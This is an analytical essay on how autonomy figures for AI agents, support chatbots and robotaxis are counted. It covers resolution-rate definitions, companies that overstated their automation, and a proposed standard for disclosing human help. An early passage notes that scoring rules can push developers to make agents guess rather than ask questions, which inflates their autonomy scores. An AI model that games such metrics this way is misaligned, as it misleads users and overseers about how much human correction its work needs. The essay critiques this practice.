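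A question from an agent is much harder to interpret as evidence of ability. In Anthropic's sample, the most common reasons for stopping were to offer a choice between approaches (35%), gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), and request missing credentials or access (12%). An agent without a password can't log in, however capable it is, and a human contractor would also have to ask. An agent that offers two designs might have been able to choose the better one alone, or might have correctly recognised that the choice belonged to the user.

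If every question lowers an agent's score, a developer can raise the score by making the agent guess. Suppose one agent asks 10 questions over 100 tasks and users later correct 5 of its results, while another asks none over the same tasks and users correct 20. The second agent would score better and have longer uninterrupted turns, even though it needed 20 human interventions and the first needed 15. Robotaxi companies have the same incentive when they set the threshold at which a car requests advice.

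In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the most common reason developers gave for intervening, at 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. These results and the *SWE-chat* figures of about 3% for questions and 46% for pushback suggest that current agents ask too few questions. More questions wouldn't prevent every correction, since some users were reporting code that didn't work.

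An agent can also ask too many questions. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) compared five deployed coding agents and found no public documentation of a meaningful penalty for interrupting the user. A measure of autonomy therefore has no good basis for deducting a fixed amount per question. It makes more sense to report the agent's questions separately from the user's interruptions and corrections, with the reason for each.

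The timing of an agent's questions can matter more than their number. An agent that asks three questions in its first minute and then works for eight hours takes little of its user's time, while one that asks a single question ten minutes after the user has gone to bed may do nothing until morning.

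## Resolution rates in customer service and false claims of automation

The usual measure of autonomy in customer service is the resolution rate, the share of conversations that a company counts as settled by AI without a human agent. This rate depends heavily on how the company counts customers who leave without responding. A developer who gets bad code from an agent usually complains to it or fixes the file, but a customer who gets a bad answer from a support chatbot can just close the window, and the log may look the same as if the answer had been good.

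*Autonomous Resolution*, a glossary entry from Intercom, which makes the support agent Fin, defines the term as a request that AI completes "without human intervention", ending with the customer's confirmation. Intercom bills its clients by a looser rule, charging $0.99 for a resolution if the customer either confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for anything more.

### Three definitions of a resolved conversation

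Intercom calls the first kind of resolution "confirmed" (a reply such as "Ok thanks" is enough) and the second "assumed". A customer's silence counts as a resolution only if Fin's last message was an answer. If Fin asked a clarifying question and the customer never replied, the conversation counts as abandoned and the client pays nothing.

Zendesk, a competing provider, adds a check by a language model. According to Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, a conversation in the basic messaging product counts as resolved after 72 hours of inactivity if the model classifies the reply as relevant. In the advanced product, the model checks whether the request was resolved, by default two hours after the customer's first message.

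Salesforce charges $2 per resolution for its Agentforce Help Agent. Its product head, Prasad Raje, gives the formal definition of a resolution in Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*. The conversation must have at least two turns, and the customer's final feedback must not be explicitly negative. It must also either end without the customer escalating to a human or receive explicitly positive final feedback.

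| What the customer does | Intercom | Zendesk | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms that the answer helped | Resolved | Resolved if the AI check agrees | Resolved |
| Goes silent after an answer | Resolved | Resolved if the AI check agrees | Resolved when the session times out |
| Asks for a person | Usually not resolved | Not resolved once escalated | Not resolved, unless the final feedback is positive |
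| Returns later | Deducted if the customer reopens the same conversation | No deduction listed | Only events within the conversation count |

Intercom counts resolutions in two cases that don't fit the glossary's definition. Some clients have Fin collect details before it transfers a customer to staff. If the customer asks for a person and then stops replying without giving the details, Intercom still counts a resolution. It also counts one when an employee joins the conversation after Fin has answered, provided the customer hadn't asked for more help.

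Salesforce also promised buyers more in its marketing than its rule provides. In its launch statement, it promised no charge if the customer "walks away unhappy". But Raje told Martin that a silent session counts as resolved when it times out, which takes two hours in messaging and ten minutes on the phone, and that if a customer closes the tab, "we have no visibility into why". The promise therefore covers only customers who express their unhappiness before they leave.

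### One thousand conversations

Suppose a shop's AI agent has 1,000 conversations in a week. In 300 the customer confirms that the answer helped, in 350 the customer goes silent after an answer, in 250 the agent hands over to staff, and in 100 the customer leaves early, before getting an answer. The shop could report any of these resolution rates:

$$\frac{300}{1000} = 30\% \qquad \frac{300+350}{1000} = 65\% \qquad \frac{300+350}{1000-100} \approx 72\%$$

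The first counts only confirmed cases, the second adds silent customers, and the third also drops early exits from the denominator. Dropping them is reasonable when someone types "hi" and disappears, since there was nothing to resolve, but less reasonable when people left because the agent kept asking questions instead of answering. Sher's *Fin AI Agent reporting* uses "abandoned" for any customer who left before Fin could provide an answer, so the term covers both cases.

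Two related measures, containment and deflection, would give a still higher figure. Containment counts every conversation that no human joined, so, as Fini's *Resolution rate* points out, it includes even abandoned chats. The shop's containment rate is 75%, because 750 conversations never reached staff. Deflection often means much the same thing. Zendesk counts a conversation as deflected if it doesn't end in escalation, even if it ends with the default reply that the agent gives when it has no better answer. However, Microsoft warns that each organisation has its own definition of deflection.

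A company can also publish a containment figure and call it "resolution." On its help site, Salesforce defines a resolution as an interaction that ended without a handoff to a human, and it tracks customer-confirmed resolutions separately.

In May 2026, Zendesk broadened its headline measure, the automated resolution rate. The rate used to include only "verified" resolutions, where additional signals confirm a satisfactory outcome. It now also includes "contained" ones, where the AI handled a meaningful request and no human was involved (*Announcing changes to AI agent reporting*, 2026). If the model verified all 300 confirmed conversations in the example and 200 of the 350 silent ones, the new definition would raise the shop's rate from 50% to 65% without any change in the agent.

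Zendesk warned clients about the increase and still bills only for verified resolutions, so the new rule doesn't raise anyone's bill. Zendesk is also converting up to two years of past conversations to the new categories, so a client's dashboard may show no jump in May and may no longer match a report the client printed in April.

### How many silent customers got help?

The shop's true resolution rate is between 30% and 65%, assuming that every confirmation was sincere and that nobody who left early or reached staff had already got what they needed. The exact rate depends on how many of the 350 silent customers got what they needed, and there is little evidence about customers like them.

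Jovanović, who works for Outlearn, a company that sells a competing support agent, analysed all 29,003 conversations that its clients' agents handled between October 2025 and August 2026 (*The AI resolution rate gap*). The AI closed 45.9% without a human and handed over 5.7%. In the other 48.4%, the visitor left or stopped after reading an answer. Counting all of those as successes would raise the resolution rate from 45.9% to 94.3%.

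Outlearn has an interest in making its competitors' figures look inflated, and its data can't show how many of the silent visitors were satisfied. Its survey of other companies' claims is easier to check. Jovanović read the pages of twelve competing providers in September 2026, and ten published a resolution figure, ranging from 60% to 98%. Only three of the ten defined a resolution, and none said how many conversations its percentage was based on.

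Customer surveys give much lower numbers. Gartner (2024) surveyed 5,728 customers in December 2023 and found that self-service fully resolved only 14% of issues, and only 36% of those that customers called "very simple". That survey predates the current agents and covers every form of self-service, so it doesn't measure how well Fin works today. An earlier survey by Gartner (2023) is more useful for comparing companies. Among customers who used a chatbot at some stage, 58% resolved a return or cancellation but only 17% resolved a billing dispute. At those rates, a shop whose conversations were 80% returns and 20% billing disputes would resolve about 50%, while a shop with the opposite mix would resolve about 25% with the same chatbot.

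A language model could read silent conversations and estimate which customers were satisfied, as Zendesk's check does. Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, tested this approach on 70,450 support conversations from an online fundraising platform that uses Intercom. Customers had rated 3,911 of them (5.55%), and 355 of those had a low score (1 to 3 out of 5). GPT-5.4, reading only the text, identified 31% of the low-scoring conversations and missed about 245. About half of its low-score predictions were correct.

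Potteiger didn't test Zendesk's check, and people who leave ratings may differ from people who don't. Still, the result suggests that dissatisfaction often barely shows in the text. One customer wrote politely about a refund that wouldn't go through, thanked the agent, and then gave a rating of 1, commenting that the process was "too convoluted". Intercom's rule could count a failure like this as a confirmed resolution because the customer thanked the agent.

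Whether customers come back with the same problem would be better evidence. Intercom deducts a resolution when someone returns to the same conversation, but a person who gives up on a chat may well start a new one or phone instead. In *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), a user of Intercom's forum asked the company to report how many customers open a new conversation within a set period. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), another user said they could find nobody discussing the question. Zendesk's billing rules treat one person's visits over different channels as separate interactions, so a failed chat can still be recorded as resolved even if the customer then phones.

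A company could also ask its silent customers whether they got the help they needed. If the shop reached a random 100 of its 350 silent customers and 60 said yes, its estimated resolution rate would be 51%, with a 95% interval of roughly 48% to 54%, which is far narrower than 30% to 65%. The phone calls would take perhaps two days.

Providers paid per resolution have a financial reason to leave the question open. Intercom's *Was that helpful?* (2025) acknowledges that detecting resolutions directly affects the company's revenue. It also states that the company considers confirmed resolutions more valuable than assumed ones because they give a clearer signal, but Intercom charges $0.99 for either kind.

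### What Salesforce found when it read the conversations

The AI agent on Salesforce's own help site at first handed only 1% of conversations to staff. Bernard Slowey, who ran the project, told VentureBeat that the team celebrated this figure until it read the conversations and found frustrated customers asking for a person while the agent kept trying to help. Salesforce made it easier to reach staff, and the handoff rate rose to about 5%. By most measures of autonomy, this made the agent worse, but Salesforce reports that customers were more satisfied.

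In mid-2025, the company said that the agent resolved 84% of queries and had cut the number of support cases by 5%. These figures are hard to reconcile if a resolution means that staff had one less problem to deal with. The agent was handling 45,000 conversations a week, and Salesforce puts its support requests at around two million a year:

$$45{,}000 \times 52 \times 0.84 \approx 1.97 \text{ million resolutions} \qquad 2{,}000{,}000 \times 0.05 = 100{,}000 \text{ fewer requests}$$

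That is about one fewer support request for every 20 resolved conversations. Many of the other 19 customers would probably have read a help page instead of contacting staff, so the agent may well have helped them. The true ratio may be better, because the 5% could include earlier months when the agent was less busy. But a buyer who expected an 84% resolution rate to cut the support team's work by 84% would be badly disappointed.

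The later figures are lower. Semjonova, in *What Is Coming Next for Salesforce's Infamous Help Portal?*, reported 62% in March 2026, after Salesforce had begun asking customers at the end of a conversation whether the agent had solved the problem. The new survey and easier access to staff seem likelier explanations than a decline in the agent's performance. In its June launch statement, Salesforce claimed a resolution rate of 70% for 4.3 million inquiries, and by September its help site put it at "more than 63%" for over five million conversations. If both were totals since launch, the agent would have resolved only about 140,000 of the 700,000 conversations in between, or 20%. A drop that steep is hard to believe, so the two percentages probably cover different periods or count different things.

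Salesforce (2026) completed its purchase of Intercom, by then renamed Fin, on 10 September 2026, and advertised an average resolution rate of 76% for the Fin agent. Salesforce also publishes a rate of 63% for another of its agents, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gap comes from the definitions.

### Nate's shopping app

Even if these companies count resolutions generously, an AI agent did answer the customer. The shopping app nate was accused of using people to do the work its founder credited to AI.

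The startup Nate offered one-tap purchases from any online shop. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million, telling investors that AI completed the purchases without human intervention except in unusual cases where it failed. In 2022 the technology news site The Information reported that people had manually handled between 60% and 100% of transactions in 2021. Nate called doubts about its technology baseless. It ran out of money in January 2023 and sold its assets.

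Federal prosecutors in New York charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud in April 2025, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filed a civil suit. Prosecutors alleged in the indictment that the app's automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand.

Nate's claim allowed for some human help in "unusual cases," and a company could argue about whether a contractor who corrects a delivery address has completed the purchase. But even at the low end of The Information's range, people handled most transactions, which can't all be "unusual" in any ordinary sense. If the prosecutors' figure is right, almost no transactions were automated.

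### Presto's drive-through orders

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system that takes spoken orders at drive-through restaurants. In a January 2025 order, the SEC found that Presto had misled investors. The company hadn't disclosed that another company owned the speech recognition technology in its early commercial units. When Presto later installed its own technology, it claimed to have eliminated human order-taking, although the vast majority of orders still needed human intervention.

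Presto, which had already left the Nasdaq stock exchange, settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it not to break the same rules again but imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and financial condition, among other reasons.

Presto had changed its wording before the order. Bloomberg reported in December 2023 that the company had claimed its system could take more than 95% of orders without any human intervention, then revised this to "without any restaurant or staff intervention". By then, Presto had disclosed in its filings that workers in countries such as the Philippines helped with more than 70% of orders.

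The two percentages can both be true, because someone abroad entering an order is not restaurant staff. The revised figure is arguably the right one for a restaurant owner deciding how many people to put on a shift. It is less useful to an investor because it leaves out the remote workers' wages, which grow with every order, much as a robotaxi's driverless mileage leaves out its remote staff. Presto's old wording was wrong, but the new wording was narrow and defensible once the company disclosed the remote workers.

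### Human review in Amazon's shops

In shops with Amazon's Just Walk Out system, customers take what they want and leave without paying at a till. Amazon said that cameras, shelf sensors and AI together work out what each person took. In April 2024, as Amazon was removing the system from its US Fresh supermarkets, reporting by The Information drew wide attention. The outlet reported that about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022 had needed human review, and that more than 1,000 people in India worked on the system.

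Amazon disputed this account. It said the workers mainly labelled video to train the AI. It also said they checked only a small minority of purchases, where the system couldn't determine what someone had taken, but it didn't give a figure.

The disagreement may be partly about what "review" means. Someone who labels a video a week after the customer has paid is improving the system, and the sale itself needed no human help. But if someone watches the video to decide whether the customer took one yoghurt or two before Amazon charges the card, the sale depends on that person. A figure of 700 in 1,000 could include both kinds of work. Separating them would require a count of how often reviewers decided or changed a receipt, which Amazon would have but outsiders don't.

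The Just Walk Out dispute is therefore much less clear than the other two. Amazon announced in January 2026 that it would close its own Go and Fresh shops but has continued to offer the technology to other businesses.

### When a generous definition becomes a false statement

A resolution rate that counts a customer's silence as a resolution is generous, but it isn't false if the company publishes the rule. A buyer can read Intercom's definition, ask for the confirmed and assumed rates separately, and decide how much weight to give the assumed rate. Of the ten providers in Jovanović's survey that published a figure, seven didn't define a resolution. Their figures may be accurate by some internal rule, but buyers can't tell what they count.

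A claim is false when no reasonable reading of its words matches what happened, as prosecutors allege of nate's claims. To prove that a false claim is also fraud, US prosecutors have to show that the person intended to deceive, but the SEC could act against Presto without alleging intent.

A company can also mislead people with a figure that is correct under its own rule. Suppose the shop in the example tells its investors that AI solved 65% of its customers' problems without human intervention, and its phone records show that half of the silent customers called the next day about the same problem. The shop calculated the 65% exactly as its software provider does, but it knows that staff dealt with 175 of those 650 customers.

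## How the same log yields different autonomy figures

We can use an invented log to change one counting rule at a time while keeping the work the same. Suppose System A does 1,000 jobs in 500 hours of operation, and people help with 340 of the jobs. To keep the arithmetic simple, no job gets more than one kind of help.

| What a person does for System A | Jobs | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
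| Takes control | 20 | 6 | 120 |
| Answers a question | 80 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Resets the scene or the system | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| Finishes a job that A abandoned | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| Corrects the result afterwards | 150 | 8 | 1,200 |
| All help | 340 | 5.6 on average | 1,910 |

System B does the same 1,000 jobs in the same 500 hours. People take control in 60 jobs, correct 40 results afterwards, and give no other help. Each takeover or correction takes as long as it does for System A.

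### Adding one kind of help at a time

Each row of the next table counts everything in the rows above it as well.

| Help counted so far | A: jobs "without intervention" | B: jobs "without intervention" | A: human minutes | B: human minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 98% | 94% | 120 | 360 |
| Answers | 90% | 94% | 160 | 360 |
| Resets | 85% | 94% | 310 | 360 |
| Finishing abandoned jobs | 81% | 94% | 710 | 360 |
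| Corrections | 66% | 90% | 1,910 | 680 |

A's maker could accurately report any of the five figures in A's column. A scores four points higher than B if only takeovers count as intervention. When all human help counts, B scores 24 points higher and needs 11.3 hours of human time, compared with 31.8 for A.

The row at which A and B swap rank depends on the unit. By share of jobs, A falls behind B once answering a question counts as intervention, because A asks questions in 80 jobs. Those answers take only 40 minutes in total, so A still needs less human time than B until the count includes time spent finishing A's abandoned jobs. A buyer whose staff are always at their desks may reasonably care about the minutes, while a buyer who wants to run the system overnight will care more about how many jobs stop to wait for a person.

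*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case that resembles this reversal. The researchers tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits, in which an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury after a CT scan. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. The researchers calculated that for each system to meet a 76% reliability requirement, a clinician would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's finished audits and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

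The system with the slightly better score therefore needed about a third more review. Its lead of 0.3 points amounts to about two cases in 750, so the scores are effectively tied and the amount of human review separates the systems. By contrast, A clearly leads B on takeovers. The reason for the difference in review is still useful because, as Chatrath and colleagues explain, a system that is right 80% of the time may or may not be ready to use, depending on whether anyone can identify the wrong 20% and send them to a person.

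### Jobs, hours or steps

People spend 31.8 hours helping A during 500 hours of operation, or 6.4% of operating time. Someone could describe A as working without people 93.6% of the time, although people help with a third of its jobs.

Time between interventions depends just as much on which acts count as interventions. A goes 25 hours between takeovers but only 88 minutes between jobs that needed any kind of help.

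Dividing by operating time also makes a slower system look more autonomous. If A worked at half the speed and needed the same help, the human share would fall from 6.4% to 3.2%. Similarly, a slower model makes a coding agent's turns longer.

A researcher can get several figures from a record of takeovers alone. *I3L* (2026), a paper on training mobile robots through human corrections, calculates the number of takeovers, the share of time under human control and the length of each takeover. For A, these are 20 takeovers, 0.4% of operating time and 6 minutes. If the operator let go of the controls for a second in the middle of every takeover, the log could show 40 takeovers of about 3 minutes each, but the share of time under human control would hardly change.

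For software agents, researchers often count steps instead of minutes. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for people and agents working together, defines the "human intervention rate" as the share of all steps that humans take. Suppose A takes 40 steps per job, a person takes 10 steps in each takeover, and an answer counts as one step. People then take 280 steps and A takes 40,000, so the rate is 0.7%, even though people took over or answered in 10% of jobs.

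*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) divides human steps by the agent's steps rather than by all steps. The two formulas give nearly the same number when human steps are rare, but if a person and an agent each take half the steps, dividing by all steps gives 50% and dividing by the agent's steps gives 100%. The paper also measures how often control returns to the agent after a person steps in. A's abandoned jobs would score zero on this measure because a person finishes them.

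*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), which covers agents for chemistry, proposes dividing the number of mandatory human approvals by the number of consequential decisions. This rate measures the permission a system has rather than the help it receives, so if A's design requires no approvals, its rate is zero however often people help it.

None of these figures includes the time people spend looking for mistakes, though someone had to find the 150 results that needed correcting. If a person spent one minute checking each of A's 1,000 results, the total would rise from 31.8 hours to 48.5, or 9.7% of operating time. Such checking is common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% relied primarily on human evaluation.

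### Which choices change the figure most

To compare the choices, we start with A's full count of 66% and change one rule at a time. The last two rows need extra assumptions. For the choice of helpers, we assume that A's maker counts only help from its own staff, while customers do the 50 resets and a contractor finishes the 40 abandoned jobs. For the records, we assume that half of the corrections are missing from the log.

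| Choice | Change to the full count | New figure | Gain in points | A real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which acts count | Takeovers only | 98% | 32 | California's disengagement reports |
| What the denominator is | Operating time instead of jobs | 93.6% | 27.6 | Cruise's share of time in remote sessions |
| Which runs to include | The easier 500 jobs only | 88% | 22 | Aletheia's answers to Erdős problems |
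| When help counts | Nothing after A stops | 85% | 19 | Corrections to Claude Code's work |
| Who counts as a helper | The maker's own staff only | 75% | 9 | Presto's "restaurant or staff" wording |
| Who records and checks | Half the corrections go unlogged | 73.5% | 7.5 | Support customers who leave silently |

If 60 of the 340 helped jobs were among the easier 500, A did 88% of the easier jobs without help. The other 280 would then be among the harder 500, so A did 44% of those without help. Publishing only the 88% would give a buyer with difficult work a figure twice as high as they could expect.

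The gains can't be added together, because the choices overlap. Counting only takeovers already leaves out the corrections, so also ignoring everything after A stops would make no difference.

A developer can also raise the figure by automating work that people did. If a program handled A's 50 resets, as in the robot drawer tests, and a second model answered A's 80 questions, as simulated users do in benchmarks, the full count would rise from 66% to 79%. Unlike the changes in the table, this would save people some work, but only about three of the 31.8 hours.

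### What depends on the invented numbers

The order of the choices in that table depends heavily on the invented numbers. If the easier half had contained 170 of the helped jobs, the same as the harder half, choosing it would not have raised the figure. If it had contained none of them, the figure would have been 100% and the choice of runs would have mattered most.

Switching the denominator from jobs to hours can also lower the autonomy figure. A's jobs take 30 minutes on average. If they took 3 minutes and needed the same help, human time would equal 64% of operating time, and A's figure would be 66% by jobs but 36% by hours.

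The mix of jobs also affects the figure. If 900 of the next 1,000 jobs were easy and A did as well on each type as before, its full count would rise from 66% to about 84%. Averaging the two types with equal weight would keep it at 66%. *I3L* also weights its tasks equally when it calculates an overall mean.

Assuming that no job gets two kinds of help gives A the lowest possible full count. If every job with a takeover, question, reset or abandonment were also one of the 150 that needed correcting, people would have helped with only 150 jobs and the full count would be 85%, but the human time would still be 31.8 hours.

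The reversal between A and B is more robust. A would keep its lead on the full count only if people helped with fewer than 80 of its jobs in ways other than takeovers, but the log has 320 such jobs. A also needs more human time than B no matter how quickly people make the corrections, because the other help takes 710 minutes for A and 360 for B.

In any log, counting another kind of help as intervention can lower the share of jobs done without intervention or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. A maker that wants a high figure therefore has a reason to count fewer kinds of help.

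### How many systems one person can look after

Researchers on human-robot interaction have long measured autonomy by how much of a person's attention a robot needs. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start with neglect tolerance ($NT$), the time a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. They combine this with interaction effort ($IE$), which is roughly the time the person spends dealing with the robot each time. Robot attention demand ($RAD$) is then the fraction of the person's time that the robot uses:

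$$RAD = \frac{IE}{IE + NT}$$

Fan-out ($FO$) is an estimate of how many such robots one person can operate at once:

$$FO = \frac{1}{RAD} = \frac{IE + NT}{IE}$$

A robot that someone steers continuously has almost no neglect tolerance, so its attention demand is close to 1 and so is its fan-out.

To apply these formulas to the log, let the average time between helped jobs stand for neglect tolerance, and assume that the 500 hours exclude the time people spent helping. A then works for 88.2 minutes between helped jobs and takes 5.6 minutes of someone's time at each:

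$$RAD_A = \frac{5.6}{5.6 + 88.2} \approx 6.0\% \qquad FO_A = \frac{1}{0.060} \approx 17$$

| Help counted | A: attention demand | A: fan-out | B: attention demand | B: fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 0.4% | 251 | 1.2% | 84 |
| Takeovers, answers and resets | 1.0% | 98 | 1.2% | 84 |
| All help | 6.0% | 17 | 2.2% | 45 |

One person could apparently look after 251 copies of A or only 17, depending on which kinds of help count as intervention. The middle row is arguably the most useful for planning a control room, because corrections can wait. The last row is better for deciding how many people to employ.

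Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use a slightly different formula. They found that timing how long a robot could run after being left alone gave estimates that were too high. Users redirected robots early when they saw a dead end ahead or didn't trust the robot to get past an obstacle. The researchers therefore divided activity time ($AT$), which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or gets another command, by interaction time ($IT$):

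$$FO = \frac{AT}{IT} \qquad AT = O \times IT + NT$$

Here $O$ is the share of the interaction during which the robot keeps working. If A works throughout the interaction, $O$ is 1 and the result is still about 16.7. If A stands still while someone helps, $O$ is 0 and the result is 15.7. The two cases always differ by one robot, which hardly matters for A but matters a lot for a system with a fan-out of two.

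Olsen and Wood tested the formula with volunteers who guided simulated robots through mazes. The most capable type of robot had a fan-out of 5.11 when obstacles filled 35% of the maze and 9.09 when they filled 22%. In another test, running a simpler robot at a fifth of its top speed raised its fan-out from 1.62 to 4.44. Fan-out therefore depends on the robot's speed and task, and a maker could raise it by choosing an easier task or slowing the robot down.

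In practice, one person would also be able to look after fewer copies than calculated here. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot needs attention, working out its situation, solving the problem and giving the command. A log may record only the time spent giving the command. If choosing a system and understanding its situation took two more minutes for each of A's 340 helped jobs, its fan-out would drop from 17 to about 13. Requests can also arrive at the same time. A person looking after 16 copies of A would be busy 96% of the time, so many copies would have to wait for help.

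Work done before the run can matter even more. Olsen and Goodrich count re-engineering and reprogramming a robot as interaction. If an engineer had spent 100 hours preparing A for these jobs, its attention demand would be about 21% and its fan-out less than 5. If those 100 hours were spread over 10,000 similar jobs, attention demand would be only 7.7%. A short trial and a long deployment may therefore yield different figures even if the system performs equally well in both.

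### How much a perfect record proves

Suppose A's maker improves the system, then runs it 300 times with no interventions. The true intervention rate could still be about 1%.

The reasoning takes only a few steps. If the true chance of an intervention is $p$ and runs are independent, the chance of 300 runs without one is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

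$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.99\%$$

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three to surgeons who report no complications. Dividing 3 by the number of patients gives the approximate upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the complication rate, and the approximation works well for samples of more than 30. For 300 runs in which an event never occurred, the upper limit is 1%.

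| Runs without an intervention | Exact 95% upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

The limit is the highest rate still plausible given the record, so the true rate may be far below it, or even zero. A short demonstration rules out very little. For example, the original System A, with takeovers in 2% of jobs, would go 20 jobs without a takeover about two-thirds of the time.

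Measuring the rate of very rare events takes very large samples. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock used the same method to calculate that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers (1.09 deaths per 100 million miles). They estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

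The rule also assumes that the runs are independent. If the 300 runs were 10 tasks repeated 30 times each, and every repeat of a task had the same outcome, they would provide only as much evidence as 10 runs, and the upper limit would be 26%.

Strigini (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, that this kind of calculation also assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same. If engineers rewrote A's harness after run 200, only the last 100 runs would describe the current version, and its upper limit would be 3%.

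The limit also applies only to the acts that the maker counted as interventions. If "no interventions" meant only that no one took over, people could still have corrected 45 of the 300 results, the same proportion as in the original log.

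## What a comparable report would have to state

Two autonomy figures are comparable only if readers can recalculate both under the same rule. The invented log makes this possible because it lists each kind of help separately. If System A's maker had published only "98% without intervention", nobody outside the company could have worked out that the figure is 66% when all help counts as intervention. A useful report therefore gives the separate counts, so that readers can apply the rule they choose.

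### The minimum report

Eight parts would be enough for most purposes:

| Part | What the report would state |
|---|---|
| Task and conditions | What the system had to do, where, under what conditions, and which version did it |
| Human help | Each kind of help, with the number of times it happened and the minutes people spent on it |
| Helpers | Who could step in, how many were on duty, and whether they could advise, approve or take control |
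| Help before and after | Hours that people spent preparing, tuning, checking, correcting and recovering |
| Runs | Every run attempted, every run excluded, and the reason for each exclusion |
| Denominator | Total runs and hours of operation, plus any unit the field prefers |
| Outcomes | How many runs ended well, by what test, and how many of those had no help |
| Records | Who kept the log, who checked it, and what it could not capture |

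The report must also state how many runs involved any help at all. Readers can't work this out by adding up the counts for each kind of help, because one run may need both a reset and a correction. In the invented log, the full count could range from 66% to 85%, depending only on how much the kinds of help overlap.

If the system stood idle until someone came, the report should give the waiting time as well as the working time. The *AutoEval* robot test lost five hours of testing to three resets that took an estimated three minutes of work.

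The report has to state whether an empty entry means "none", "not recorded" or "withheld". Figure logged human interventions during its robot's work at BMW but published no count, so a reader could easily assume there were none.

Preparation is the hardest part to measure in hours, since any system depends on years of engineering. A workable limit is to count only the work people did specifically for the tasks being reported. The report should give the number of runs that shared this work and include whether anyone tuned the system on the same tasks that produced the result.

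### Waymo's report, with the blanks marked

Waymo is a fair test case because it publishes more than most companies. Of the seven companies that Senator Markey questioned, only Waymo said in its letter to him how many remote staff it had. The entries below come from that letter and describe Waymo's service in mid-February 2026.

| Part | Public | Blank |
|---|---|---|
| Task and conditions | Paid driverless trips in six US cities, with over 3,000 cars | How the need for help varies by city and time of day |
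| Human help | Agents check whether cars are empty or clean, answer questions about a scene and suggest paths | Number of requests, number answered, number that changed the car's plan, minutes spent |
| Helpers | About 70 agents on duty, who advise but don't drive; a US team handles collisions | Number of roadside staff; help from passengers, police and passers-by |
| Help before and after | Staff clean, charge and repair cars, test the technology and arrange towing | Hours for all of this; number of tows and retrievals |
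| Runs | Over 400,000 paid trips a week | Trips that failed or ended early |
| Denominator | Over 4 million miles a week | Hours of operation |
| Outcomes | 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers in the same areas, over 127 million miles | Share of trips completed without any help |
| Records | Waymo logs every interaction with an agent; TÜV SÜD audited the programme in 2025 | The counts themselves, and any outside check of them |

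Most of the missing items are counts, and Waymo probably has many of them already, since it says it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan staffing. The most important are how many requests the cars made, how many a person answered, how many answers changed what the car did, and how many minutes agents spent on them. With these numbers, readers could replace the upper limit of 1.8 agent-minutes per trip with the real figure.

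TÜV SÜD, a certification company, spent several days at a remote assistance centre and assessed whether the agents' work counted as advice rather than remote driving under the industry's definition. If Waymo published counts, an auditor could also compare them with a sample of the log.

Some information would be missing even if Waymo disclosed everything it has. For example, the company's log may not show that a passer-by lifted a traffic cone off a car's bonnet, so the report would have to list such help as "not recorded".

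Tesla's report would have more gaps, because its letter describes what its remote operators may do but gives no number of operators, cars, trips or miles.

### One researcher's time ledger

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) contains the kind of time record that Waymo's entry lacks. Hickey, who specializes in mathematically checking software and hardware, directed five long-running Claude agents over 37 days ending on 11 August 2026. The agents wrote a compiler, proofs in number theory and a small processor design, which Hickey submitted for manufacture. Lean checked the proofs, and no person reviewed them.

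For the last 4.86 days, Hickey measured how long he was engaged in the work. The result was 37 hours 21 minutes out of 116 hours 40 minutes, nights included:

$$\frac{37.35}{116.67} \approx 32\% \qquad\qquad \frac{37.35}{4.86} \approx 7.7 \text{ hours a day}$$

The agents worked through some nights alone, but the project also took a full working day of one expert's time every day. Hickey grouped his activity into 45 blocks and counted any gap of up to 20 minutes as time engaged. The total therefore includes short phone calls and time he spent only watching, but it probably leaves out any thinking he did away from the computer.

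Hickey's first count was 44 hours 25 minutes. An audit then showed that the coordinating agent had been typing messages into the other agents' terminals, which the logs had recorded as a person's keystrokes. Comparing the logs with the coordinating agent's transcripts proved that 11 hours 50 minutes of the activity came from a machine. The total fell by only about seven hours, presumably because Hickey was also active during some of that time.

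Other fields could most usefully copy Hickey's rule for making such corrections. He required machine proof before excluding time from the human total, because a lower total makes the agents look more autonomous. The exception is four minutes whose author the records didn't identify. He excluded those minutes but reported them, so a reader can add them back.

Under the same rule, a robotaxi company would count a car's request for help as human help unless it could prove from its log that the car had moved on before anyone answered. It would also count a test driver's takeover unless it could document a routine reason, such as the end of a shift.

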